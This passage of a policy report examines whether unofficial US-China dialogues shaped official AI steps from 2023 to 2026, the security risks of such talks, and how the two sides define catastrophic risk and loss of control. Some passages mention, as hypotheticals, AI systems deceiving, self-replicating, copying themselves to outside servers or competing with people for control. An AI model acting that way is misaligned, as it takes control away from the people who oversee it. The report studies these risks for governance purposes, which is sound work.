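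The anonymous participant went further, telling DefenseScoop in May 2024 that AI "probably wouldn't have been" among the seven results of the Woodside summit without Track II dialogues. Shanahan made the strongest claim of the four, telling KPBS that the presidents' nuclear statement was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue" in Track II.

Andrew Forrest, who helps to fund the Brookings dialogue, told the webinar that the progress on human control "came from the publication of a common glossary". This is very unlikely, because the teams did not publish their glossary work until August 2024, when the governments had already been negotiating over the nuclear statement for months.

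Kahl may have brought an existing government position into the dialogue. He had served in Biden's Pentagon before he led the American delegation, and the administration had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons.

### Woodside: the decision to open talks

The anonymous participant explained how Track II could have put AI on the Woodside agenda. The subject was so complicated that officials on both sides had to become "comfortable" with it before they could recommend it to their leaders. Former officials helped by visiting their old colleagues and telling them about the talks "over a beer".

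This is plausible on the American side, because someone who proposes a topic for a summit needs to know what the Chinese might say about it, and a former colleague who has spent several years listening to Chinese experts can help. The participant only hoped that something similar was happening on the Chinese side. It is possible, since Xiao and Zhu said that the Brookings and Tsinghua teams sent reports to government departments, but they did not say who read them.

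A dialogue may also have originated the idea of official talks, because Fu Ying and John Allen pubicly called for them in 2020. But by the autumn of 2023, officials could have thought of it themselves. ChatGPT had drawn governments' attention to AI, and China had issued its own governance initiative in October. *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement* notes that both countries signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in Britain that November. Officials in both governments were therefore already willing to discuss the subject in a diplomatic text.

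At his press conference after the summit, Biden said the meeting had built on months of "high-level diplomacy", according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden in a Press Conference* (2023). He was speaking about the whole summit, not AI in particular, and a president has reasons to praise official diplomacy.

AI was also one of many subjects on which the two governments were renewing contact. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs later said they had restarted or established more than 20 channels during Biden's term. If both wanted a steadier relationship, AI was easy to add, because agreeing to talk committed neither to a particular policy.

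Beijing also had its own reasons to discuss AI. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told the South China Morning Post (2024) that China hoped to gain insight and influence from international discussions even if the United States did not want to cooperate on developing AI. He added that China wanted to be seen as a responsible power and to lead in some areas of international governance.

For comparison, a Track 1.5 dialogue on US-China nuclear relations had run for about 15 years by 2019, according to Pacific Forum (2024), a think tank in Honolulu. One of its main goals was to build a foundation for official talks. But *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* (Santoro, 2022) reports that Chinese experts in such meetings resisted American calls for an official dialogue. They argued that China's arsenal was small and that secrecy helped deter an attack. The two governments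 resumed official talks on nuclear arms in November 2023, but these soon stalled, The Express Tribune reports.

AI reached the official agenda after only about four years of Track II meetings. Secrecy, rather than the quality of the preparation, probably explains the difference from the nuclear dialogue. Official nuclear talks threatened secrecy that Beijing valued, while a general conversation about AI did not. Unofficial talks may make an official step easier once both governments want it, but the nuclear dialogue suggests that they cannot make governments want it.

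### Why the Geneva meeting disappointed

The delegations wanted to discuss different things. They met for seven hours in a Geneva hotel, with about nine officials on each side, according to The Japan Times (2024).

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who led | Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, both responsible for technology | Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
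| Other bodies present | Department of Commerce | Ministries for science and for industry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office |
| What it wanted | A detailed discussion of the most extreme risks | Relief from export controls, and a leading role for the United Nations in AI governance |
| Complaint about the other side | Misuse of AI, including by China | American restrictions on China's AI sector |

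Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, blames the failure on this mismatch. The Americans brought technical experts, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that Yang's department does not usually handle technical negotiations on AI governance. Beijing seemed to see the talks, like earlier talks on climate, as a way to stabilise the whole relationship.

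Four people who attended gave a harsher description two years later, in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). They said the Chinese dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in an interview for the same article that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to restrict a capability "as being a trap". The suspicion is understandable, since the United States was already denying China advanced chips.

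The same four recalled that the American delegation had arrived with high hopes, but US officials had promised less in public. TechCentral reported that one official told reporters beforehand that the two countries "certainly don't see eye to eye" on many AI topics, but that communication could make the world safer. A week after the meeting, Harjani (2024) wrote in *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* that it was not meant to produce any substantive outcome. Officials may have hoped for more than they admitted, or the meeting may have come to seem more disappointing after the talks stopped.

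Hass, who was not in government at the time, criticized the meeting more bluntly. In a Brookings podcast in July 2026, he called it "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda and of what they would achieve. Yet he and Kahl had published their advice in April 2024 to help with this preparation. Hass faulted the Biden administration's diplomacy but did not discuss whether the advice had reached the delegations.

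In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on the IDAIS red lines in Beijing and presented them to senior Chinese officials. Two months later in Geneva, the Chinese delegation apparently treated loss of control as a theoretical danger. This casts doubt on the view that unofficial talks had prepared both governments to discuss it. Either the scientists' warning had not reached the delegates, or the delegates had other priorities.

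Participants in the Brookings dialogue also knew that Chinese experts had doubts about AGI. At the Brookings webinar, Hass said that his Chinese colleagues seemed more sceptical about when, or even whether, it would arrive. Lu Chuanying did not expect the current technical approach to lead to AGI. Dong Ting said that many Chinese researchers and companies concentrated on practical applications, and Xiao Qian described a "very fierce debate" within China. An American official who had heard this before Geneva would hardly have expected an easy conversation about runaway AI. Hass did not say when he first noticed the difference, so it is unclear whether the participants could have warned the White House in time.

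Participants in the unofficial talks could compare definitions and play war games, but they could not ease export controls or promise that a government would leave those controls off the agenda. They could only offer advice, and the governments seem to have followed little of it. Hass and Kahl had recommended a discussion of military AI and unintended escalation, but neither government listed a defence ministry among the bodies present. The Japan Times reports that officials from both sides stressed a shared desire to prevent a nuclear war triggered by a computer, but Washington already had its own reasons to raise that subject.

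In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) judges the meeting more kindly than Hass did. He concedes that it produced no significant results, but writes that the two sides identified critical risks that needed more work. Helen Toner, an analyst at Georgetown University, proposed a stricter test at the time, saying in *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement* that the "real verdict" would be whether the talks continued. The two governments then went more than two years without another official dialogue on AI, as Xiao (2026) points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.

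### Human control of nuclear weapons

The United States had committed to human control long before Lima. Paul Scharre of CNAS told the Associated Press that Washington had pledged in 2022 to "always maintain a human in the loop" for nuclear use, and that China's military had not done the same (Keaten, 2024, *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*). In a 2023 speech, Sullivan announced that the White House would seek a global accord to stop AI from authorising nuclear use without a human in the decision, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. By November 2023, members of Congress from both parties were supporting a bill to require human involvement (The Washington Times, 2023).

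All of this came before April 2024, when Hass and Kahl first reported the principle as an agreed point of their dialogue. The teams may have discussed it privately much earlier, since Schneider's first scenarios included AI and nuclear use. But neither team listed it among the agreed points in 2020, and no text published from the dialogue before the American pledge contains it.

China had also joined a short declaration on nuclear risk before. The Pentagon's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* records that the leaders of China, the United States and three other nuclear powers affirmed in 2022 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Both governments were therefore already familiar with agreeing to a brief shared principle.

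The two governments were probably discussing a statement on human control by the time of Woodside. Some Chinese media reports predicted that the presidents would make one there, though they did not, according to the Arms Control Association's *Underlying Challenges and Near-Term Opportunities for Engaging China*. Sullivan, who took no part in the Track II dialogues that participants credit, writes that the Lima sentence took "more than a year of negotiation". If so, the negotiation began no later than Woodside, almost five months before Hass and Kahl published.

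According to Sullivan, the Chinese were sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and an agreement with Washington would also have exposed a difference between Beijing and Moscow, because Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. AI experts might have eased the scepticism, but they could do little about China's relations with Russia.

Beijing resisted commitments on AI and nuclear weapons until late in 2024. Just before the Geneva meeting, the United States was urging China to join a declaration on the subject, according to Table.Media's *AI dialogue* (2024). Chhabra, who had co-led the American delegation in Geneva, said in June that China did not accept the American policy of restricting AI in nuclear use, according to The Washington Times (2024). China also declined to sign a text from a conference in Seoul, which a reporter described to Sullivan as ruling out AI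 in nuclear launches.

Chhabra spoke less than three months after Hass and Kahl reported agreement between their teams. Chinese experts with links to the state had accepted the principle, but their government still had not. The experts may still have had an effect, because governments can take months to change position, but anyone who credits the dialogue has to explain why Beijing agreed in November and not in June.

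Sullivan did not explain the change in Beijing's position either. When a reporter in Lima asked about it, he said he couldn't speak to China's decision-making and added only, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today" (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). He did not mention unofficial talks in any of his answers about the agreement.

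China's own interests may explain why it agreed. Lima was the last meeting between Biden and Xi before Donald Trump returned to office, and the Chinese foreign ministry wrote that both sides wanted a "smooth transition". A joint statement would show that the relationship could still produce results, and would support the image of responsibility that Tong Zhao had described. The statement also required little of China, since Sullivan told the reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI, and Scharre had called human control "a low bar".

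Track II could still have helped with the wording. Sullivan's 2023 proposal required a human in the decision loop, while the presidents spoke in Lima of maintaining "human control over the decision". Hass and Kahl had written in April that humans "must maintain control over" the final decision, which is closer to the Lima text. But "human control" was already a common term in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, and the presidents left out the dialogue's point that humans must also be responsible for the decision.

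Chinese participants could also have assured officials in Beijing that the American proposal was not a trap. This seems the most likely way Track II contributed, because the Chinese team included people their government had reason to trust. But none of the Chinese speakers at the Brookings webinar described such a conversation, and CISS had left the nuclear principle out of its own April 2024 summary.

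Shanahan's claim that the statement was "only possible" because of Track II requires much more than this. It would mean that more than a year of official negotiation would have failed without the unofficial talks. Sullivan calls such talks valuable but writes that there is "no substitute" for direct contact between governments. He has an interest in crediting official diplomacy, as Shanahan does in crediting Track II, but Sullivan was in office throughout the negotiation and knew what his government had proposed and how Beijing had replied.

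### A verdict on each step

The grades below, from lowest to highest, are "unlikely", "weak", "plausible" and "strong". A claim is plausible if there was a way for the talks to have had the effect and the dates allow it. It would be strong if a document, or an official who took no part in the dialogues, also confirmed it.

| Official step | Unofficial talks originated it | Unofficial talks prepared officials for it |
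|---|---|---|
| Agreement to open talks, November 2023 | Weak | Plausible for American officials, weak for Chinese ones |
| Geneva meeting, May 2024 | Unlikely, because it carried out the Woodside agreement | Weak |
| Statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Unlikely | Plausible, but not as a necessary condition |

The unofficial talks probably made some American officials more comfortable discussing AI at the 2023 Woodside summit between Biden and Xi. But the wider repair of relations and the sudden importance of AI could have produced the same agreement without the unofficial talks. The evidence for their influence would be stronger if it included a note from a White House official who had doubted the idea of discussing AI until a participant in the talks briefed them.

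Of the official steps, the Geneva talks have the weakest evidence of unofficial preparation. If participants in the unofficial talks briefed the delegations, the two sides still lacked a common agenda, and the Chinese delegation was still unwilling to discuss runaway AI. Most of what the officials discussed appears to have developed separately from the unofficial talks.

The principle in the nuclear statement probably did not originate in Track II, because the United States had already pledged to follow it in 2022. The dialogue may still have helped Beijing trust a proposal Washington was already making. The best evidence would be a Chinese official's account of why Beijing agreed in November 2024 to wording it had resisted in June.

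## Security objections to the talks, and the replies

Even a dialogue with little influence on governments can do harm if a participant gives a rival something useful. American critics have raised several such objections since 2023, mostly to engagement with China in general. IAPS has studied two of the risks in unofficial AI talks most closely, in the 2023 guide by Guest and colleagues and in a May 2024 brief on what participants can safely discuss. IAPS considers the talks promising, so both studies look for ways to make them safer rather than reasons to stop them.

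### Two kinds of leak

IAPS distinguishes "proliferation" from "unintended capabilities disclosure". Proliferation spreads knowledge of how to build AI systems that could serve as weapons or have both civilian and military uses. Unintended disclosure reveals AI capabilities that a country's government wants to keep secret. For example, an engineer would contribute to proliferation by explaining how to train a model to find software flaws. Mentioning only that the company's unreleased model already finds such flaws would reveal a capability, but not how to reproduce it.

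If a rival learned that the other country's AI-assisted cyber defences were strong, it could invest in more sophisticated attacks. If it learned that the AI running a power grid was easy to fool, it could attack the grid. It might also act more boldly once it was less uncertain about what it faced.

People can reveal capabilities without describing them directly. If a company says it has started testing its models for a particular danger, listeners may conclude that the models now pose that danger. They may draw the same conclusion, perhaps wrongly, if one delegation keeps bringing up AI-assisted cyberattacks.

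Participants can avoid spreading know-how by not discussing technical detail, but even a very general remark can disclose a capability, so the two kinds of leak need different safeguards.

### Why safety methods can help a rival

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a common way to make a model safer. People pick the better of two answers from the model, and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the ones they chose. The method can teach a model to refuse to help build a bomb. It also teaches the model to follow instructions, which makes it more useful for almost everything else. A rival who learned an improved version of the method could therefore build both a safer chatbot and a better assistant for writing code for cyberattacks.

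Guest and colleagues argued in 2023 that critics should not overstate this risk. Researchers who want to share an insight can already publish it or present it at a conference, and those who want to keep it secret will presumably do so at a dialogue too. Guest and colleagues conceded an exception for insights that a participant is willing to discuss but has not yet published. This matters most when company scientists attend, because they are likely to know about unpublished work.

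The guide recommends setting rules against sharing technical specifics and choosing participants who are likely to follow them. Organisers could also leave out researchers who build the most advanced models, unless the dialogue particularly needs them. That would reduce leaks but exclude the people who know most about what current systems do.

The 2024 brief lists seven groups of lower-risk topics. IAPS does not claim that any of them is free of risk, as the last column of the table shows.

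| Theme | What participants could discuss | What could still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' practices | Risk assessments, outside audits, deliberate attacks on a model to find faults, and company safety frameworks | A sudden tightening of safeguards could reveal a more capable model |
| National rules | Lessons from each country's regulation, and which risks a country can manage alone | Views on the most urgent risks could draw on tests of unreleased systems |
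| International rules | Risks that need joint action, new institutions, and red lines | Evidence from unreleased systems |
| Preventing spread to third countries | Norms for publishing research, joint bodies, and ways to share AI's benefits | Details of how companies protect their models from theft |
| Safety risks | How accidents or misuse could become catastrophic, and what recent research implies | Failures seen only in unreleased systems |
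| Technical safety methods | Safety when AI systems interact, ways to stop them from seeking power, and detection of unusual behaviour | Details of the systems that use these methods |
| Safety tests | Standards for independent tests, and technical methods for testing whether a model can evade oversight | Methods that also help to build more capable AI agents |

The last row leaves out technical methods for testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Testers often use prompts or extra training to bring out these abilities, so a good test for weapons knowledge can also show a rival how to obtain that knowledge. A country would find it harder to turn a model's ability to escape its operators into a weapon against someone else. By this reasoning, scientists could share tests for the IDAIS red lines on self-copying and deception more safely than tests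 for the lines on weapons and cyberattacks.

A better method for blocking dangerous requests could also help to block political speech in China, because the country requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values".

### The request for Mythos

A meeting organised by the Carnegie Endowment in Singapore in April 2026 gave critics a concrete example. A representative of a Chinese think tank pressed staff of the American company Anthropic to give Beijing access to Mythos, a new model that is exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic refused. Liberty Times' *美中AI競爭升溫 紐時：中國智庫爭取Anthropic開放模型遭拒* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report, classes the exchange as Track II. According to La Nación's *China quiso acceder al modelo de IA más avanzado de Anthropic*, the request was not an official demand from the Chinese government, but it alarmed the White House's National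 Security Council. Some officials took it as a sign that Beijing would try every possible way to get access to the model.

A month later Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that official AI talks with China would probably "involve intellectual property theft". The Singapore episode is weak evidence for this, because the representative asked openly and got nothing. The request also showed Washington how much some people in China wanted the model. There are also easier ways to copy American technology than through a dialogue. According to The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, the US government is concerned that Chinese companies use American models to train their own.

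Still, the meeting gave the representative direct access to Anthropic's staff. An employee could reveal more than the company would like, particularly after several friendly meetings. IAPS warns that some participants may deliberately share sensitive information to build trust.

### Spies in the room

The anonymous former official who took part in the Thailand dialogue assumes that someone at every meeting is assigned to collect information on the Americans. "That's okay," the official told DefenseScoop. "We actually want to impart information." A report sent through Chinese intelligence would deliver the message faster.

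This reply works for anything the Americans intend to say. If they want Beijing to know that they consider a type of weapon unreliable, it hardly matters who writes the report. But the reply doesn't cover what they reveal by accident, or what a spy could learn about the participants. An intelligence service could use a list of someone's Pentagon contacts, or a copy of their phone, long after the meeting. The Americans also can't check the report, so an officer who distrusts them could write that they are using safety as an excuse to slow China down.

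The 2024 IAPS brief covers leaks caused by the topics on the agenda, but not the possibility that attending makes people easier targets for espionage. Organisers can reduce that risk with ordinary precautions, such as asking participants to leave their work devices at home and to report unusual approaches afterwards.

Some Americans value talks because they gather information. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, as saying in July 2026 that dialogue is "how we get visibility into where China is going". She was discussing the official talks, and argued that without dialogue Washington would be less able to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Her argument may persuade sceptics in Congress, but a Chinese security official could cite it as a reason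 to keep China's scientists at home. The American team in the Thailand dialogue also briefed the Pentagon, so its Chinese counterparts had similar grounds for caution.

Participants may also come under suspicion in their own country. Guest and colleagues warn that some observers could see them as treacherous, and that officials could accuse them of conducting foreign policy without permission. They suggest inviting people from other countries and making clear that everyone speaks only for themselves. They also think organisers neither could nor should hide participants' names from governments.

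### Participants who must keep to the official line

Guest and colleagues advise organisers of unofficial talks to invite people who are well connected to those the talks are meant to influence and who are willing to look beyond official positions. Former American officials can often offer both. In China the two qualities may conflict, because a scholar may keep access to officials by staying close to the government's position, and one who speaks freely may have no officials to brief.

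If Chinese participants can only repeat published policy, the exchange is unequal, because the Americans reveal a range of candid opinions, including criticism of their own government, and hear little they could not have read. Defenders of the talks usually reply that people close to a government are good at carrying messages to it. Soviet scientists at the Pugwash Conferences were in a similar position, yet Guest and colleagues cite a history that credits Pugwash with contributing to the Limited Test Ban Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

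China's official position can also change. In September 2026, China's spy chief published an article warning that runaway AI could threaten the Communist Party's control. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that the article accurately reflected private thinking in Xi's government (*AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington*, 2026). After an article like this, even a cautious Chinese scholar can discuss loss of control without departing from official policy.

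Influence over the Chinese military is harder to establish. Retired Chinese officers have joined the military dialogues, but nobody in the published accounts names a weapon, test or procedure that the Chinese military changed as a result. Even on civilian AI, a participant may need to persuade several agencies. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither government has a structure that combines the technical capacity to evaluate models with authority over national security. This gap also weakens the American participants' influence on their own government.

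Guest and colleagues recommend telling participants at the start how little influence some of them have. Otherwise, when an institution acts against the views its own scholar expressed, the other side may think the scholar was lying.

### Paying for the conversation

In a letter to Biden published days before the Woodside summit in November 2023, Republicans on the House committee on China praised his tighter chip controls but complained that he put engagement ahead of sanctions, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Select Committee Republicans Criticize Administration's China Approach* (2023). Mike Gallagher, the committee's chairman, said Washington had made "repeated concessions" over the past year and Beijing none. He called for an end to "zombie engagement", the Washington Examiner's *House Republicans tell Biden to ‘reverse his misguided policy’* reports. Gallagher was criticizing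 Biden's China policy as a whole, but IAPS acknowledges that people who share his view may distrust unofficial AI talks even if nothing leaks.

Both parties have made this complaint. In May 2026, shortly before Trump was due to visit Beijing, the Select Committee Democrats (2026) objected that his administration had not said publicly what he was willing to give up.

Critics also fear that Beijing will use safety talks to attack export controls, as the Chinese delegation did in Geneva in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment describes a possible "chips for safety" bargain, in which Washington would ease its controls on advanced chips in return for stronger Chinese safety commitments. This could be a bad deal for Washington because China could use the chips at once, while American officials might be unable to verify the safety measures.

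The main reply is to keep safety talks separate from economic disputes. *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, opposes any package deal and argues that the talks should be insulated from the economic contest. Kimmel, the former diplomat, agrees that export controls should stay in the economic channels that already deal with them. But Washington can't keep the subjects separate on its own. A social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. If Beijing shares that fear, it has a reason to raise export controls whenever safety comes up.

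This objection applies less to unofficial talks, because scholars cannot grant export licences. They can discuss safety even when their governments disagree about chips. The risk comes later, if Beijing demands concessions in return for making the scholars' proposals official policy.

A related objection is that Beijing benefits from talks that achieve nothing. Kimmel reports that China hawks think long negotiations delay changes China dislikes while making it look responsible. He calls their points fair and adds that both governments may want to talk without acting. But delay harms the United States only if Washington postpones its own measures during the talks.

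### When nobody answers the phone

During the 2023 balloon incident, Lloyd Austin, then the US defence secretary, called the Chinese military on the Defense Telephone Link, a crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Kimmel fears that an AI hotline could go unused in the same way if an incident became politically sensitive. The US and Chinese presidents were nevertheless to discuss an AI incident channel in 2026.

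An agreed channel could make people feel safer than they are. Suppose an AI system from one country starts attacking hospitals in the other, and nobody knows whether a person ordered it. Officials who expected an explanation by telephone may have planned little for how to respond without one. Silence could make matters worse if they took it as a sign of guilt.

Written promises can fail too. During Xi's state visit in 2015, the two governments agreed not to steal trade secrets through cyberattacks "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to companies. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. An AI agreement would face the same problem if it banned deliberate attacks but excused accidents.

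Defenders reply that the talks should aim for visibility, which requires less trust. *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* proposes only that each side see enough of the other's fears and safety work that neither uses suspicion to justify recklessness. The article's own figures show that this visibility is limited. Citing Concordia AI, it reports that China's monthly output of papers on the safety of the most advanced AI rose by roughly 60 per cent from June 2025 to April 2026, but that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results alongside any release in the past year. The number of papers could therefore easily give Americans too much confidence in Chinese practice.

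### What former negotiators expect

Kimmel polled 13 people about official AI safety talks. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked on AI safety or took part in Track II talks about it. He asked them to rate each of 12 possible topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility, meaning the chance that government talks would lead to meaningful progress, and for value in reducing serious risks.

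| | Former officials (7) | AI safety and Track II group (6) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of cooperation | Broadly agreed that it was valuable | Agreed, and saw the topics as more urgent |
| Feasibility | Above 50 per cent for only two of the 12 topics | Higher than the former officials' ratings on nearly every topic |

The former officials thought only two topics were more likely than not to succeed: nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to repair weaknesses in open-source software. The presidents had already reached an agreement on nuclear risk. Software repair would help both countries because they use the same open-source code, but Kimmel notes that it would require close cooperation.

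When he combined feasibility and value, four topics ranked highest: AI's contribution to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats; biosecurity controls on models; dangers from non-state groups; and renewed talks on nuclear risk. The first three concern people both governments want to stop. They are useful to discuss but hard to discuss openly, because detailed tests for weapons knowledge are among the things IAPS is most reluctant to share. Delegations could compare safeguards and incidents without explaining how to make a model produce a pathogen.

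The poll is too small to measure opinion precisely. If one of the seven former officials had rated a topic two points higher, their average would have risen by almost 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Kimmel also found the former officials through his own professional contacts, and the other group through contacts and referrals. The gap between the groups could reflect the negotiators' experience of seeing agreements collapse, but it could equally reflect selection, because people who doubt that talks can work are less likely to spend years in Track II.

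The poll asked about government talks, so it does not show that unofficial ones are a waste of time. It does suggest that Track II participants may overestimate what governments will do with their proposals. Kimmel cites Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. He thinks Beijing could see such a deal as a covert way to contain China, and expects modest exchanges of information to be more realistic.

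### Which objections would defeat the purpose

The risk of leaks and espionage calls for safeguards. Organisers can choose topics and participants carefully, and companies can decide in advance what their staff may reveal. These measures will not prevent every leak, but the same information can also escape through publications, theft and the use of American models. The objection would rule out only meetings that require sensitive technical detail, such as a joint workshop on testing models for weapons knowledge.

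Governments decide whether to make concessions. Washington can refuse to make any in exchange for talks, and it can keep its own safety measures in place while talks continue. If Beijing then refuses to meet, the official talks end, but scholars can still talk.

The unequal position of Chinese participants may be more damaging. If they can neither say anything beyond official policy nor reach decision-makers, the talks cannot prepare official steps, even if nothing leaks. American participants could test this by asking their counterparts to take a specific proposal home and return with a ministry's reaction, even an unfavourable one.

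A crisis channel is useless if one side will not answer when relations are bad. Regular drills would show that the line works and that someone has authority to answer, but not whether either side would answer in a real crisis. Each government would therefore still need a plan for an unanswered call.

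## Unofficial talks while the official channel was idle, 2025 to spring 2026

The two governments held no official talks on AI between the Geneva meeting of May 2024 and Donald Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in May 2026. Unofficial groups kept meeting after Trump returned to office in January 2025. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams held three more rounds of talks, and the IDAIS scientists met in Shanghai and London.

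Less prominent groups also discussed AI. On 28 February 2025 the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA) held a video meeting on the risks of AI governance. CPIFA's *The Third Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2025) lists a senior vice president of Baidu and Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, on the Chinese side. Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, led the American side. In April, Tsinghua's CISS and the Carnegie Endowment held an online dialogue whose subjects included the spread of AI to developing countries, according to CISS's *CISS and Carnegie Endowment for International Peace Co-host* (2025).

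Most of this information comes from short notices by the Chinese hosts. They list subjects and speakers but leave out disagreements, and they have a reason to present each meeting as a success. One disagreement is public because the participants discussed it at an open event.

### The disagreement over AGI

At the Brookings webinar on 10 January 2025, Ryan Hass asked the panel why his Chinese colleagues seemed more sceptical about AGI than the Americans were. Jacquelyn Schneider said that a narrow AI system might steer a missile, whereas AGI could replace human judgement about whether to start a war or escalate one, possibly to nuclear war.

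Dong Ting of CISS attributed the gap partly to philosophy. In Chinese thought, she said, people build up intelligence through experience and setbacks, in a process that never reaches absolute truth. Western thought also allows for knowledge that goes beyond experience, which may make a complete general intelligence seem more achievable. She also gave practical reasons, including the Chinese focus on useful products and many experts' doubts that large language models were the only route to AGI. She added that Chinese start-ups had to make money quickly, while American investors could wait for speculative research to pay off.

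Lu Chuanying stressed that he was giving a personal view. He based his doubts about the current approach on the AI he had used, which was good at generating text and images. But he did not rule out AGI, saying that people tend to overestimate what a technology will do soon and underestimate what it will do eventually.

Dong's philosophical explanation is the weakest. If a national tradition made people doubt AGI, most Chinese scientists would doubt it too, but Xiao Qian told the same audience that some of them strongly believed AGI was coming. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin had been warning since 2023 that AI might escape human control. Dong herself said that many Chinese experts expected breakthroughs within about five years. Today's models also learn from enormous numbers of examples, which is closer to the learning from experience that she considers Chinese.

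There is better evidence for her practical explanation. In August 2025 China's State Council issued an "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through the economy. That October, American and Chinese delegates to a dialogue on the digital economy contrasted a "scale-first" American approach aimed at AGI with a "diffusion-first" Chinese one, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025). But this evidence shows only what Chinese companies and officials were working on, and a company can sell practical products while believing that AGI is near.

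Chinese policymakers also take the possibility seriously. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, as quoted in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), does not rule out sudden leaps in intelligence, after which an AI system might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control. The gap Hass noticed in the dialogue was real, but it does not represent a settled Chinese view.

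Even so, it would make an agreement on loss of control harder to reach. The agreement would impose burdens now, such as tests, delays and perhaps outside inspections, to prevent a future danger. A government that thinks the danger is remote will see mostly the burdens, and may suspect that its rival wants to slow it down.

The two governments could also interpret the same promise differently. If they agreed to notify each other before a company trained an AGI system, American officials might think this applied to next year's models, while Chinese officials might conclude that they had nothing to report. Schneider argued that AGI lies on a spectrum and that the important point is when leaders believe they have it, because they may then let it make strategic decisions. If so, a government could cause a disaster by trusting a system less capable than it believed.

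Negotiators could avoid part of this problem by limiting what AI systems do, whether or not anyone calls them AGI. That would require a shared understanding of "loss of control", which the Brookings and Tsinghua teams took up later that year.

### Three rounds on AI risk

Brookings later said that "mutual interest, not mutual trust" sustained the dialogue, since both governments recognised that AI could increase the risk of unintended escalation. The teams met in Munich on 13 and 14 February 2025, in Dubai that November and in Munich again in February 2026. More than 30 people attended each round.

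Tsinghua CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025) describes a broader agenda than the earlier work on weapons. The teams discussed more than 20 terms for AI risks, including "catastrophic" and "existential" risk, and how to sort risks by level. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic chaired the session on risk levels, giving an American AI company a visible role in a dialogue that former officials and retired officers had led. The participants also ran a simulation about AI in military command.

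In Dubai the teams discussed what "loss of control" means. According to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025), they ran one exercise on non-state actors that threaten national security and another on AI systems that behave inconsistently. They also discussed AI and nuclear weapons, starting from the statement Biden and Xi made in Lima.

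Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the teams met in Munich and again worked on the terminology of loss of control. They added biological security and AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) to the topics. None of the three notices reports a specific point both teams agreed on.

### Two definitions of loss of control

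As with the first glossary, the teams published separate definitions. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) says that the two sides proposed 20 risk terms and each defined nine. The Americans added nine terms to the Brookings glossary on 15 March 2025.

The American definition of catastrophic risk covers events that permanently harm at least 20 per cent of a nation's people, or make at least half of its infrastructure or liveable environment immediately unusable. For the United States, with about 340 million people, 20 per cent is about 68 million. A disaster that killed ten million Americans would not qualify unless it permanently harmed many others or did enough physical damage. The definition of existential risk applies the same percentages to the whole world, so it includes events that humanity would survive, although many writers reserve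 the term for extinction or permanent collapse.

The Americans added one more term on 20 January 2026, the day Tsinghua CISS published its report on loss of control. The new term was therefore probably "loss of control", which the American glossary defines as a situation where humans are "unable to direct or oversee an AI system". Possible causes include deception, self-improvement and self-replication.

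Li Qiang, a military law scholar who wrote the Chinese report, found no established Chinese definition of loss of control for AI and proposed his own. He defines it as occurring when a system "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives", or when people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. Because either condition is enough, his definition is wider than the American one.

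Suppose a hospital's AI system recommends dangerous doses because its designers gave it a badly chosen goal, and the staff notice and switch it off. Li's definition covers this case because the system did not do what people intended, but the American definition does not, because the staff could still oversee and stop it. Both definitions apply if an AI agent copies itself to outside servers and nobody can stop it.

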